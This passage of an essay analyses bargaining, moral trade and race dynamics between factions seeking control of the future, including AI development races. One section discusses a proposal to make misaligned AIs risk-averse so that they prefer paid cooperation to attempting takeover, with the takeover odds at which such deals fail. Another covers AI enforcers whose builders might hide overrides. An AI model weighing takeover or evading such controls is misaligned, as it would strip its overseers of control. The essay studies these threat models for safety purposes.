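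This extra discount makes sense only if the scores measure how good the outcomes are, because scores based on which gambles the ecologists would accept already include their caution.

Buchak's theory would change two results that hold for expected value. Factions with linear value would gain from dividing resources, since a guaranteed half would be worth 50 to them, while an even chance of everything would be worth 25. Moral uncertainty would also become a reason to divide. The trustee from the earlier example has a credence of 0.7 in A's values. Giving each side half guarantees the trustee 0.5, while giving everything to A has a risk-weighted value of 0.7², or 0.49.

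Whether a faction should be cautious in this way is controversial. Orthodox decision theorists hold that a preference between two gambles should not change when each is mixed with the same third possibility, and Buchak's cautious agents can violate that rule. Another objection is that caution becomes pointless over many independent choices, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. This objection is weak when there is only a single contest for control of the future.

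### Training AI systems to be risk-averse

Factions cannot easily choose how their values scale with resources, but AI developers may be able to choose this for the systems they build. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill consider a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) that wants paperclips and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources linearly, people must offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better option. In a 2026 80,000 Hours interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill puts the price at $500 trillion if taking over means capturing a world economy of about a quadrillion dollars.

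Thornley and MacAskill propose training AI systems towards this utility function, where w is the AI's wealth in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility function, u(x), rises steeply at first and then flattens just below 1, so even owning the universe is worth no more than 1, and a 50% chance of takeover is worth at most 0.50. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, an offer of x dollars is worth 0.51 × u(x), which passes 0.50 when x reaches about $394. Spread over time, this comes to a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient 10,000 times smaller would need $3.94 million, which could still be a bargain for the labour of a very capable system.

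Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's attitude to a gamble of a given size does not depend on its wealth. An agent with logarithmic utility becomes more willing to take such gambles as its wealth grows, which would be dangerous in an AI that people were paying.

The proposal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. If it gave takeover a 60% chance and payment 51%, no sum of money would be enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their method would not restrain an AI nearly certain of victory. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their misalignment or help with safety research. Too much risk aversion would also be a problem, because an AI might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to working for $394 that it would probably receive.

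MacAskill compares these AIs to citizens of rich democracies, who rarely rebel because they already live well and have a lot to lose. That is probably part of the explanation, but these citizens can also vote their governments out.

It's uncertain whether training can produce this attitude reliably. Developers can offer an AI gambles over a few thousand dollars, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution, a document describing the character they wanted, and trained models to follow it. These models never saw the format of the test questions during training, but they were still competitive with models trained directly on it. For two of the four models tested, character training carried over to unfamiliar cases better than direct training did. This is encouraging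 evidence that risk aversion can spread beyond the training examples, but it's only limited evidence of how an AI would act if it had a real opportunity to seize power.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill also relies on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If an agent maximises expected utility and turns down slightly favourable small bets at every level of wealth, it must also turn down enormously favourable large ones. Slight caution about small sums would then imply extreme caution when the universe is at stake. Rabin, however, concluded that expected utility does not explain people's caution about small sums, because they refuse small bets but accept large ones. An AI that learned its caution from human writing might be inconsistent in the same way.

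A sceptic could add that developers who knew how to instil a precise attitude to risk could presumably instil the right goals too. Thornley and MacAskill reply that risk aversion is much easier to instil. Developers can calculate exactly which gamble the AI ought to choose, but they often can't tell whether it has followed a complicated instruction correctly. Many degrees of risk aversion would also work.

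### Planets for stars

Trade can benefit even factions that have linear values and so are not averse to risk. Tomasik imagines one such faction that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another that wants to fill it with simulations of flourishing lives. The paperclip faction mainly needs planets, for the iron and carbon in steel, and the other mainly needs stars, to power its computers.

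Suppose all the planets are worth 80 points to the paperclip faction and all the stars 20, while the other faction values the planets at 20 and the stars at 80. At even odds, the race is worth 50 points to each side, and so is giving each faction half the planets and half the stars. But if the paperclip faction takes all the planets and the other faction takes all the stars, both get 80.

This gain remains even when one side is far ahead. If the paperclip faction has a 99% chance of winning, it will reject any deal worth less than 99 points to it. A deal that gives it all the planets and 95% of the stars is worth exactly 99. The remaining 5% of the stars are worth 4 points to its rival, which could expect only 1 point from the race.

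A faction can also give up resources to get its rivals to use theirs differently. In Tomasik's example, many factions want to run useful computations that happen to involve suffering. People whose main aim is to reduce suffering could give up some of the stars they might have won, and in return the others would use methods that take slightly more resources but cause no suffering.

### Moral trade

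In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the general theory of such exchanges. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he would find it fairly easy to stop eating meat. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to the poor. Victoria thinks this makes the world better because it roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, and Paul thinks so because it directs several hundred extra dollars a year to poverty relief.

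Sometimes no simple option leaves both parties better off than they would be without an agreement. For example, two people may each have a project that would go much better if they worked on it together, but each would rather work alone on their own project than help with the other's. If the situation recurs, they can take turns. If it happens only once, they can toss a coin to choose the project, or one can help the other in return for a donation to a favourite charity. A gamble can therefore be part of a good compromise when what's at stake is hard to divide.

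Even people who completely disagree about one issue can trade if they agree about another, which is why Ord's idea of cancelling opposed donations can work. Suppose two people are about to give $1,000 each to opposing gun campaigns, and both also approve of Oxfam. They needn't agree about which campaign is more effective. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each will see the two donations together as equivalent to giving their own side $500. Both should then prefer to give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam if each thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

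In practice, such trades are rare. In 2012 a website called Repledge was designed to match donations meant for Republicans with donations meant for Democrats and send the matched money to charity instead. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, the commissioners split 3–3, and the site closed before anyone could use it. Vote-swapping has been more successful. Thousands of American voters used websites in 2000 and 2004 to find partners in other states, and a federal appeals court later ruled that honest swaps without payment were lawful.

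Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe both that Paul has given up meat and that he wouldn't have done so anyway. Receipts and inspections can help with the first worry but not the second. Rival factions would face a worse version of the problem, since each could demand payment for giving up plans it never meant to carry out.

Trade is also harder when it involves sacred values, which people refuse to exchange for ordinary goods. Tomasik cites research on these values by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others. Offering money for a concession on a holy site, for instance, can make people less willing to compromise. They are more willing if the other side concedes something it holds sacred, so a deal may need to include such concessions as well as money.

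### When rivals want exactly the same thing

The paperclip and staple factions have none of these opportunities if steel is all that either wants and both use it equally well. If all the steel is worth 100 points to each faction, their scores add up to 100 however they divide it. Their expected scores from a costless race also add up to 100, whatever the odds, so any deal that gives one faction more than it expects from the race gives the other less. Adding more kinds of resource makes no difference if both factions value them in the same proportions, because neither has anything worth more to its rival than to itself.

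Such complete rivalry seems rare among people, who nearly always share some concern or differ in what they need. Where it occurs, factions that maximise expected value can gain from a compromise only by avoiding the waste and damage of a fight.

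## What fighting costs and why bargains still fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) worked out how much room for a deal the costs of fighting create, then asked why states still go to war.

### The bargaining range

Suppose factions A and B are contesting a prize worth 1. A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A the amount a and B the amount b, whoever wins.

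A's value from fighting = p − a

B's value from fighting = 1 − p − b

Let a deal give A the share x and B the rest, 1 − x. If value is linear, A prefers the deal to fighting when x is greater than p − a. B prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, or equivalently, when x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any deal with x between p − a and p + b to fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

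At even odds, with costs of 0.1 each, fighting is worth 0.4 to each side, and any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. If A's chance of winning rises to 80%, the range becomes 0.7 to 0.9. Its width is always the sum of the two costs, a + b, so it stays the same, but the range no longer includes an equal split.

Many scholars had explained wars by saying that each side expected to gain more than it would lose. Fearon replies that this explanation is not enough, because a settlement inside the bargaining range would still leave both sides better off than fighting.

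The bargaining range depends on how much each side would lose by fighting, relative to the value of the prize. Permanent control of the future is so valuable that each side might lose only a hundredth of that value even in a terrible war, in which case the range at even odds would run from 0.49 to 0.51. The leaders who decide whether to fight can personally lose even less if soldiers and citizens suffer most of the harm. Risk aversion widens the range, as it did in Moorhouse's model of the United States and China.

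### How effort consumes the prize

Rivals can waste a prize without any violence, simply by spending money and effort to win it. In a model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and nobody gets their money back. A rival that spends x on a prize worth V, while the others spend Y between them, can expect:

expected profit = V × x / (x + Y) − x

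One more dollar of spending raises the expected winnings by V × Y / (x + Y)² dollars. It pays to keep spending until this falls to exactly one dollar. If n equal rivals all reason this way, Y is (n − 1) times x, and solving for x gives:

spending by each rival = V × (n − 1) / n²

total spending = V × (n − 1) / n

For a prize of $100, this means:

| Rivals | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected profit of each | Equal share without a contest |
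|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | $50 | $25 | $50 |
| 5 | $16 | $80 | $4 | $20 |
| 10 | $9 | $90 | $1 | $10 |

Two rivals waste half the prize and five waste 80% of it, although nobody is making a mistake. If one of two rivals raised its spending from $25 to $35, its chance of winning would rise to 58%, but its expected profit would fall to about $23.

Both would gain by agreeing to spend only $5 each. Their odds would still be even, and each could expect a profit of $45. But if one kept to the agreement while the other secretly spent $17, the cheater would have a 77% chance of winning and an expected profit of about $60.

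Contest spending is not always wasted. When firms race for a patent, the extra research may benefit society, as Sheremeta (2013) notes. The model also leaves out any harm the contest does to others, such as the risk of accidents when developers hurry to build advanced AI.

### What people spend in laboratory contests

Economists have tested the model by giving people money and letting them compete for a prize. Each participant chooses a bid and pays it whether or not they win. A random draw then picks the winner, with each person's chance equal to their share of the total bids. With two players and a prize of $100, a bid of $25 brings a higher expected profit than any larger bid, whatever the opponent does.

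Most participants bid too much anyway. Sheremeta's (2013) review of these experiments, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found a median overbidding rate of 72%. At that rate, two players competing for $100 would spend $43 each and waste $86 between them. Five players would spend about $138 in total, and totals above the value of the prize are not unusual in real experiments. People also overbid in all-pay auctions, where everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder is certain to win.

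Sheremeta lists several possible reasons, including mistakes, distorted judgements of probability and enjoyment of winning. Some direct evidence for enjoyment comes from experiments in which people competed first for a money prize and then for no prize. Those who spent effort just to win also tended to spend more when competing for the money.

Laboratory stakes are modest, and governments have advisers who might catch simple errors. Still, if leaders share these tendencies, the contest would waste more than the model predicts, so the factions would have more to gain from a deal. But leaders who enjoy winning or overrate their chances would also be less willing to accept one.

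### When both sides expect to win

The bargaining range depends on both sides using the same odds. Suppose that in the example with costs of 0.1 each, both sides put their own chance of winning at 70%. Each then values fighting at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and will refuse any smaller share. Together they demand 1.2 from a prize worth 1, so no split satisfies both.

Mutual optimism rules out a bargain when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 + a + b, where a and b are their costs of fighting as shares of the prize. If each cost is 0.10 and both sides put their chances at 58%, each would settle for 0.48 of the prize, so they could still agree. The savings from avoiding a fight can therefore make up for some overconfidence, but not much when the costs are small compared with the prize.

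Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance of winning if his side attacked at once. If each side's costs had been 0.1 of what was at stake, Russia would have demanded nearly 0.9 and Japan 0.4, which together exceed the whole. Japan's estimate rested on better intelligence and a clearer view of its army's recent improvements. Fearon explains that Japan could not just tell the Russians this, because they would have had no reason to believe it and revealing the plan of attack would have made the attack less likely to succeed.

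Fearon argues that ignorance alone does not explain a war between rational states, because they could remove it by sharing what they know. He draws on Harsanyi's principle that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. The states don't share what they know because they have private information and an incentive to lie about it.

The same problem arises when the sides agree on the odds but not on how much a fight would hurt. Suppose the odds are even, A's cost is 0.1, and B's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. A can make one final demand. B will concede up to 0.6 if its cost is low and up to 0.9 if its cost is high. Demanding 0.6 guarantees A that amount. Demanding 0.9 gets A either 0.9 or a fight worth 0.4, for an average of 0.65. A therefore makes the larger demand and accepts a 50% chance of war.

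Asking B about its costs would not help, since B would say they were low even if they were high. In July 1914, Russian officials warned that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its threats more believable by mobilising troops or signing an alliance, because a bluffing state might not want to pay for such steps. But these steps can also increase the risk of war.

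If rivals often held secret information about their military strength, rational leaders should become less confident of victory when the other side refuses to back down. Fearon admits that he knows of no clear case in which this happened. Ordinary misjudgement may therefore explain more mutual optimism than his theory does.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) doubts that private information can explain long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually knew each other's strength and determination well. He also points out that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew more certain of his aims.

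### Promises that one side will later want to break

Two factions can agree on the odds, the costs and each other's motives and still fight, because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise not to. Expecting to deal with each other again doesn't make the promise more believable, because whoever is shot dead can't retaliate.

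An advantage from striking first creates this problem. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, whoever attacks has a 65% chance of winning, and war costs each side 0.1. Attacking is then worth 0.55 to either side, and no division of the prize gives both sides that much, so at least one is always tempted to attack. Both would still do better on average by keeping the peace than by fighting. Fearon thinks such an advantage rarely causes a war by itself. European leaders before 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

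Changes in power are probably a more common cause. Suppose A and B are equally strong now, fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, and A's chance of winning is about to rise to 80%. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to B. After the change, A could get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by fighting and will not settle for less, which leaves B with at most 0.36. B therefore prefers to fight now. A could promise B half, but once A is stronger it will want to renegotiate. A could also give B everything until the change, but that is worth little if the period before the change is short compared with the period after it.

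In Powell's model, when both sides care enough about the future, the weakening side fights if:

rise in the rival's chance of winning × (1 − d) > d

Here d is again the fraction that fighting destroys. With d at 0.2, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. A decisive strategic advantage would be a much larger change. It might also let the leader win with almost no losses, and the leader would then have no reason to concede anything.

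The weaker side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. Before 1914, for example, Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise after its army had grown.

Deals can also change the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. A compromise that divided computing power or AI laboratories would probably raise similar fears, since whoever received them could use them to get further ahead.

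### Stakes that nobody can divide

Some disputes seem to be over things that can't be divided. Only one person can sit on a throne, and on some views of value, half of what a faction wants is worth almost nothing. Fearon accepts that such a prize could in principle make war rational, because every available settlement might lie outside the bargaining range. But he thinks this is rare in practice, because states can add money or concessions on other issues, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

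Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If each side has an even chance of winning the throne and a war would destroy a fifth of its value, the war is worth 0.4 to each. Tossing a coin for the throne gives the same odds without the damage, so it is worth 0.5 to each and both should prefer it. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still expect 0.4 from starting the war. Arbitration between companies has the same weakness if the losing company can ignore the ruling or go to court.

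Powell's argument also applies to factions that like risk. The agent who valued a brain by the square of its size would still prefer a fair lottery for the whole universe to a war that offered the same odds but destroyed part of the universe. All-or-nothing values therefore rule out dividing the universe, but they do not make fighting the best way to decide who gets it.

### Balanced growth with retaliation

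In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse considers four ways to enforce a deal between great powers during very rapid AI progress. One is for both sides to grow while keeping roughly the balance they agreed on, and to retaliate against small violations.

Suppose that cheating brings a one-time gain of 3 units and that the cheater then loses 1 unit every year to retaliation. A party that values each year at 90% of the previous one counts the future retaliation as a loss of 9 units, so it keeps the deal. If cheating also destroys the rival's power to retaliate, that loss falls to zero.

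Balanced growth therefore requires that each side can observe the other's strength, that neither can win with a single violation, and that both care enough about the future. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspections to verify compliance with their nuclear arms treaties. They also limited missile defences so that both remained vulnerable to retaliation. Each AI rival might similarly leave the others a way to disable its most dangerous systems. Dan Hendrycks and others developed this idea in 2025 under the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

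Secrecy is the most obvious weakness. Moorhouse warns that the decisive technology might be fairly easy for a country to build in secret and hard for others to detect. Tomasik raises a similar worry about agreements between distant galaxies, where nothing would stop the local rulers from destroying the inspectors. He suggests settling every galaxy with a proportionate mix of factions that can watch each other. But one faction might still eliminate the others in its galaxy before anyone elsewhere found out.

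Deterrence also costs money for as long as it lasts, and Powell observes that states may prefer a war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. In the example where fighting is worth 0.4 to each side, an equal split is worse than fighting if each side must spend more than a tenth of the prize on deterring the other.

### Renegotiating in stages

The parties could instead start with a deal that covers only a limited period. It might divide the resources they expect to use within 20 years and commit them to negotiate again near the end of that period. This would give them time to learn whether their monitoring methods work.

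Of the four, staged renegotiation protects least against a rival that pulls ahead, because each review favours whichever side is then stronger. By Powell's condition, a faction that expects to be much weaker at the next review may also prefer to fight before it. Staged renegotiation works only if power shifts slowly between reviews, or if the parties agree in advance on a minimum that no review can reduce. In either case, the arrangement needs some other means of enforcement.

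### Self-binding AI systems

A faction could also hand some decisions to AI systems that it cannot overrule. Moorhouse describes two versions. In one, an AI retaliates against any violation, even when retaliation no longer benefits the side that built it. He compares this to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation, except that the AI could match its response to the size of the offence. In the other, the AI punishes its own side for breaking the agreement.

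The punishment has to outweigh the gain from cheating. If a faction has agreed to take half the resources and could safely seize the rest, the system must be able to destroy more than half of what the faction would then own. The system must also keep that power as its owner grows stronger.

Each side would need to inspect the other's system and confirm that it did what its builders claimed. Moorhouse acknowledges that this is the monitoring problem again, since the parties would have to verify software as well as weapons. A builder might hide an override, or disable the system just before cheating. A false alarm could trigger unwanted retaliation, and a faction could use the same technology to back up threats meant to extort a larger share.

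### A jointly built enforcer

The fourth option is to create a third party that can enforce the agreement. In Moorhouse's example, the United States and China would jointly build an impartial military, run by AI systems bound to enforce what the two countries agreed. It would need enough force to defeat either country, and both would have to trust its design.

Human institutions of this kind are dangerous because whoever captures the enforcer controls everyone else. Moorhouse thinks an AI enforcer could in principle be tamper-proof and have motives that are easy to verify. But if its builders got those motives wrong, neither country could correct it. Timing is also difficult, because the enforcer must become stronger than both countries before either gains a decisive lead, and each may be tempted to attack while it is unfinished.

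In a gentler version, the rivals merge some of their functions so that neither can easily act alone. European countries merged their trade policies, and some of them their currencies, partly to make another war unthinkable. Moorhouse also cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib that the major powers develop the most advanced AI together. Joint development would reduce the risk of one side suddenly gaining a lead, as long as neither partner could run a secret programme or take over the shared one.

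### How reliable enforcement must be

Moorhouse is unsure whether any of these devices would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because the parties could combine them. He worries that leaders might find the most promising ones too strange and untested to rely on. Relying on them is harder if the deal is signed early, because people would then have the least experience with the technology that enforces it.

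A deal can be worth signing even if it might fail. Suppose a faction would get half the prize if the deal held and nothing if its rival broke it, while fighting immediately is worth 0.4 of the prize. If value is linear in the share won, the faction should sign when it thinks the deal is more than 80% likely to hold. In the logarithmic model of the United States and China at even odds, an equal division is worth about 3.7 to each side and the contest is worth 2. A 55% chance that the deal holds would then be enough.

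## How racing for decisive AI advantage shrinks the prize

In Tullock's model of a contest, two rivals waste a total of $50 competing for a $100 prize, but the winner still collects the full $100. In a race to build decisive AI, the effort to win can also destroy the prize. A developer can save months by cutting safety work, such as testing a system or finding out what goals it has learned. If people then lose control of that system, no faction's values prevail. The fraction d of the prize that conflict destroys therefore grows with how hard the factions compete, instead of staying fixed.

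In a hypothetical race, two equally strong factions each value their own victory at 1 and the other's at 0. Their haste creates a 30% chance that whoever finishes first loses control of the AI, which both value at 0. Each faction therefore expects 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 from racing. If they build the AI together more slowly, with a 10% chance of losing control, and share the result equally, each expects 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

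A stronger faction can also gain from compromise, but it will want a larger share. With an 80% chance of winning, it expects 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 from the race, so it would refuse half of the joint project, worth 0.45, but accept 80%, worth 0.72. If value is linear, a faction does better than racing with any share larger than seven-ninths of its chance of winning.

### How much safety competitors give up

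Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled how far rational competitors would cut their precautions in a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Going from full precautions to none adds 1 to a team's score, so when μ is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking.

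Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all of them choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

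s × e / μ = 1 / n

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.25 per team. If both took full precautions, each would still have an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. But when both are fully careful, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε and loses only ε/2 in expected payoff from the added risk of disaster, so neither has a reason to stay careful.

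### What enmity measures

In this model, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, the overlap term m from the expected-value formula. In that formula, m could not affect which option was better as long as shares matched the odds. Here, a low m also makes disaster more likely because it gives each team a stronger reason to cut corners. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when e is 1, 37.5% when e is 0.8, and zero when e is 0.5.

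The name "enmity" is slightly misleading, since a team can have a high e without hating anyone. A faction that considers every future but its own worthless has an e of 1, even against a rival that most people would find decent, because it considers losing to that rival as bad as a disaster. The model excludes values of e above 1, which would describe a faction that prefers disaster to its rival's victory.

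The severity of the disaster also affects e, which depends on where defeat lies between victory and disaster. If victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and human extinction −1, defeat is halfway between the other two, so e is 0.5.

Agreeing to share the prize can lower e without changing anyone's values. Suppose two all-or-nothing teams agree that the winner will give the loser a quarter of the prize. Losing is then worth a third as much as winning, so e falls from 1 to about 0.67 and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 25%. If the loser gets a third of the prize, e is 0.5 and both teams take full precautions. Promising the loser a share can make everyone safer even if the race goes ahead, as long as the teams believe the promise and value resources linearly.

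### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams with more information. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second-strongest team.

To overtake a leader that has safety level s and a lead of Δ, the second team must lower its own safety to s − Δ, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the fraction of value the second team loses when its rival wins. The two are equal at s = Δ/e, so the second team gives up once the leader's safety level falls to that point. The leader can therefore take full precautions (s = 1) without being overtaken only if its lead is at least e.

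The chances of disaster when μ = 1 are:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A team that learns it is weak, or a leader that learns a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. At lower enmity, full openness can still be safer than having each team know only about itself.

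Additional teams usually increase the danger. But if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce it by making a weak team less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, so teams cannot watch each other and respond. They also cannot hold each other to promises. Later models relax one or both of these assumptions.

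### When restraint is the best reply

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe an AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman assume that artificial superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that under these assumptions, which might seem to favour a race, racing increases the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy.

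The invented example from the start of this section can be either kind of dilemma. Suppose that a faction racing alone has an 80% chance of finishing first, and that any race carries the same chance of losing control, whether one side races or both do. Each faction then expects:

| | 30% chance of losing control in a race | 50% chance of losing control in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back and build together | 0.45 | 0.45 |
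| It races alone | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Only its rival races | 0.14 | 0.10 |

At a 30% risk, a faction gains by racing even when its rival holds back, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. At 50%, the faction prefers to hold back if its rival does, but it will still race if it expects its rival to race. This is a trust dilemma, and it can end as badly as a prisoner's dilemma if the two sides don't trust each other. But reassurance alone could solve it, whereas a prisoner's dilemma also needs some way to punish cheating.

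Sabotage is one possible punishment, and the "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" proposal by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang relies on it. According to the summary in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres could sustain cooperation between the United States and China. In the example, if that threat reduced a lone racer's chance of winning from 80% to 60%, racing alone would be worth 0.42 even at a 30% risk, and each faction would do best to show restraint if the other did. But a mistaken or poorly aimed attack could start the war that the factions want to avoid.

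*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race or pause. In the model, pausing is completely safe and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The best choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how much harm each state thinks losing control would do. That harm can be greater than the whole benefit of winning.

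If both states fear losing control enough, each pauses regardless of what the other does. If neither does, they race, especially when neither is far ahead. At intermediate levels of fear, both may want a joint pause but worry about pausing alone, or the leader may pause while the state behind tries to overtake it. A smaller advantage for the winner and moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make a joint pause easier to sustain.

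Roussel and colleagues argue that more people now recognise the danger, citing among other evidence a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But their model, which has not been peer reviewed, depends on how leaders in both countries weigh the risk. Public opinion is only weak evidence of that, because leaders might see the risk very differently from their publics.

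### Firms that can speed up or slow down

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means holding AI capabilities back to the level safety knowledge can handle.

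Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and let y be the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. Firms that pace together give up growth of (1 − g) × y. Racing is equivalent to accepting some constant yearly rate of disaster, and pacing together is better for the firms only if that rate exceeds the growth they give up. If racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety knowledge moves at half the top speed, the disaster rate must be above 10% a year for pacing to be better. This threshold would be the same if the disaster also killed millions of people, because the firms in the model care only about their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took other people's losses into account.

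The firms race when the risk is low, but racing is no longer stable when it is high. For risks in between, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that ignorance is safest, but the teams in their model had no restraint for secrecy to undermine. Openness may be safer when rivals are trying to hold back, though ignorance may be safer when they will race in any case.

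The economist Li Gan compared racing firms with firms bound by a common rule. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, used a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that three racing labs would complete this transition in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. In the model, they lead to the following results:

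| Arrangement | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the one that would be best for the labs themselves. When they decide separately, they choose a much faster pace, because each lab takes into account only a third of the danger it creates and hopes to take the commercial prize from the others. A racing lab will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces danger about 33 times as much as the labs would require if they decided together.

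One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%, but the labs would also race faster, which would undo some of the benefit.

### When a close race or a clear lead is safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that whether a race is most dangerous when it is close depends on how hostile the rivals are. In its model, two states gradually learn about a powerful technology. At each stage, a state can wait or deploy a version of it. More capable versions offer a better chance of winning but a greater risk of a disaster that harms both states.

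If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind (the laggard) has little chance of winning, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A clear lead is then safer than a tie. But a very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will gamble on technology it poorly understands. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk because the laggard can compete using a version it understands better.

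Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements can backfire, because people take more risks with technology that seems safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals refuse to use a weapon with a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to 10% and one rival then deploys the weapon, the risk has risen from zero to 10%. But further improvements help once the rivals are using the most dangerous version.

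The gap between rivals also affects whether they can make a deal. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology in exchange for the leader sharing other discoveries. When technological supremacy is very rewarding, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow.

### The case for racing

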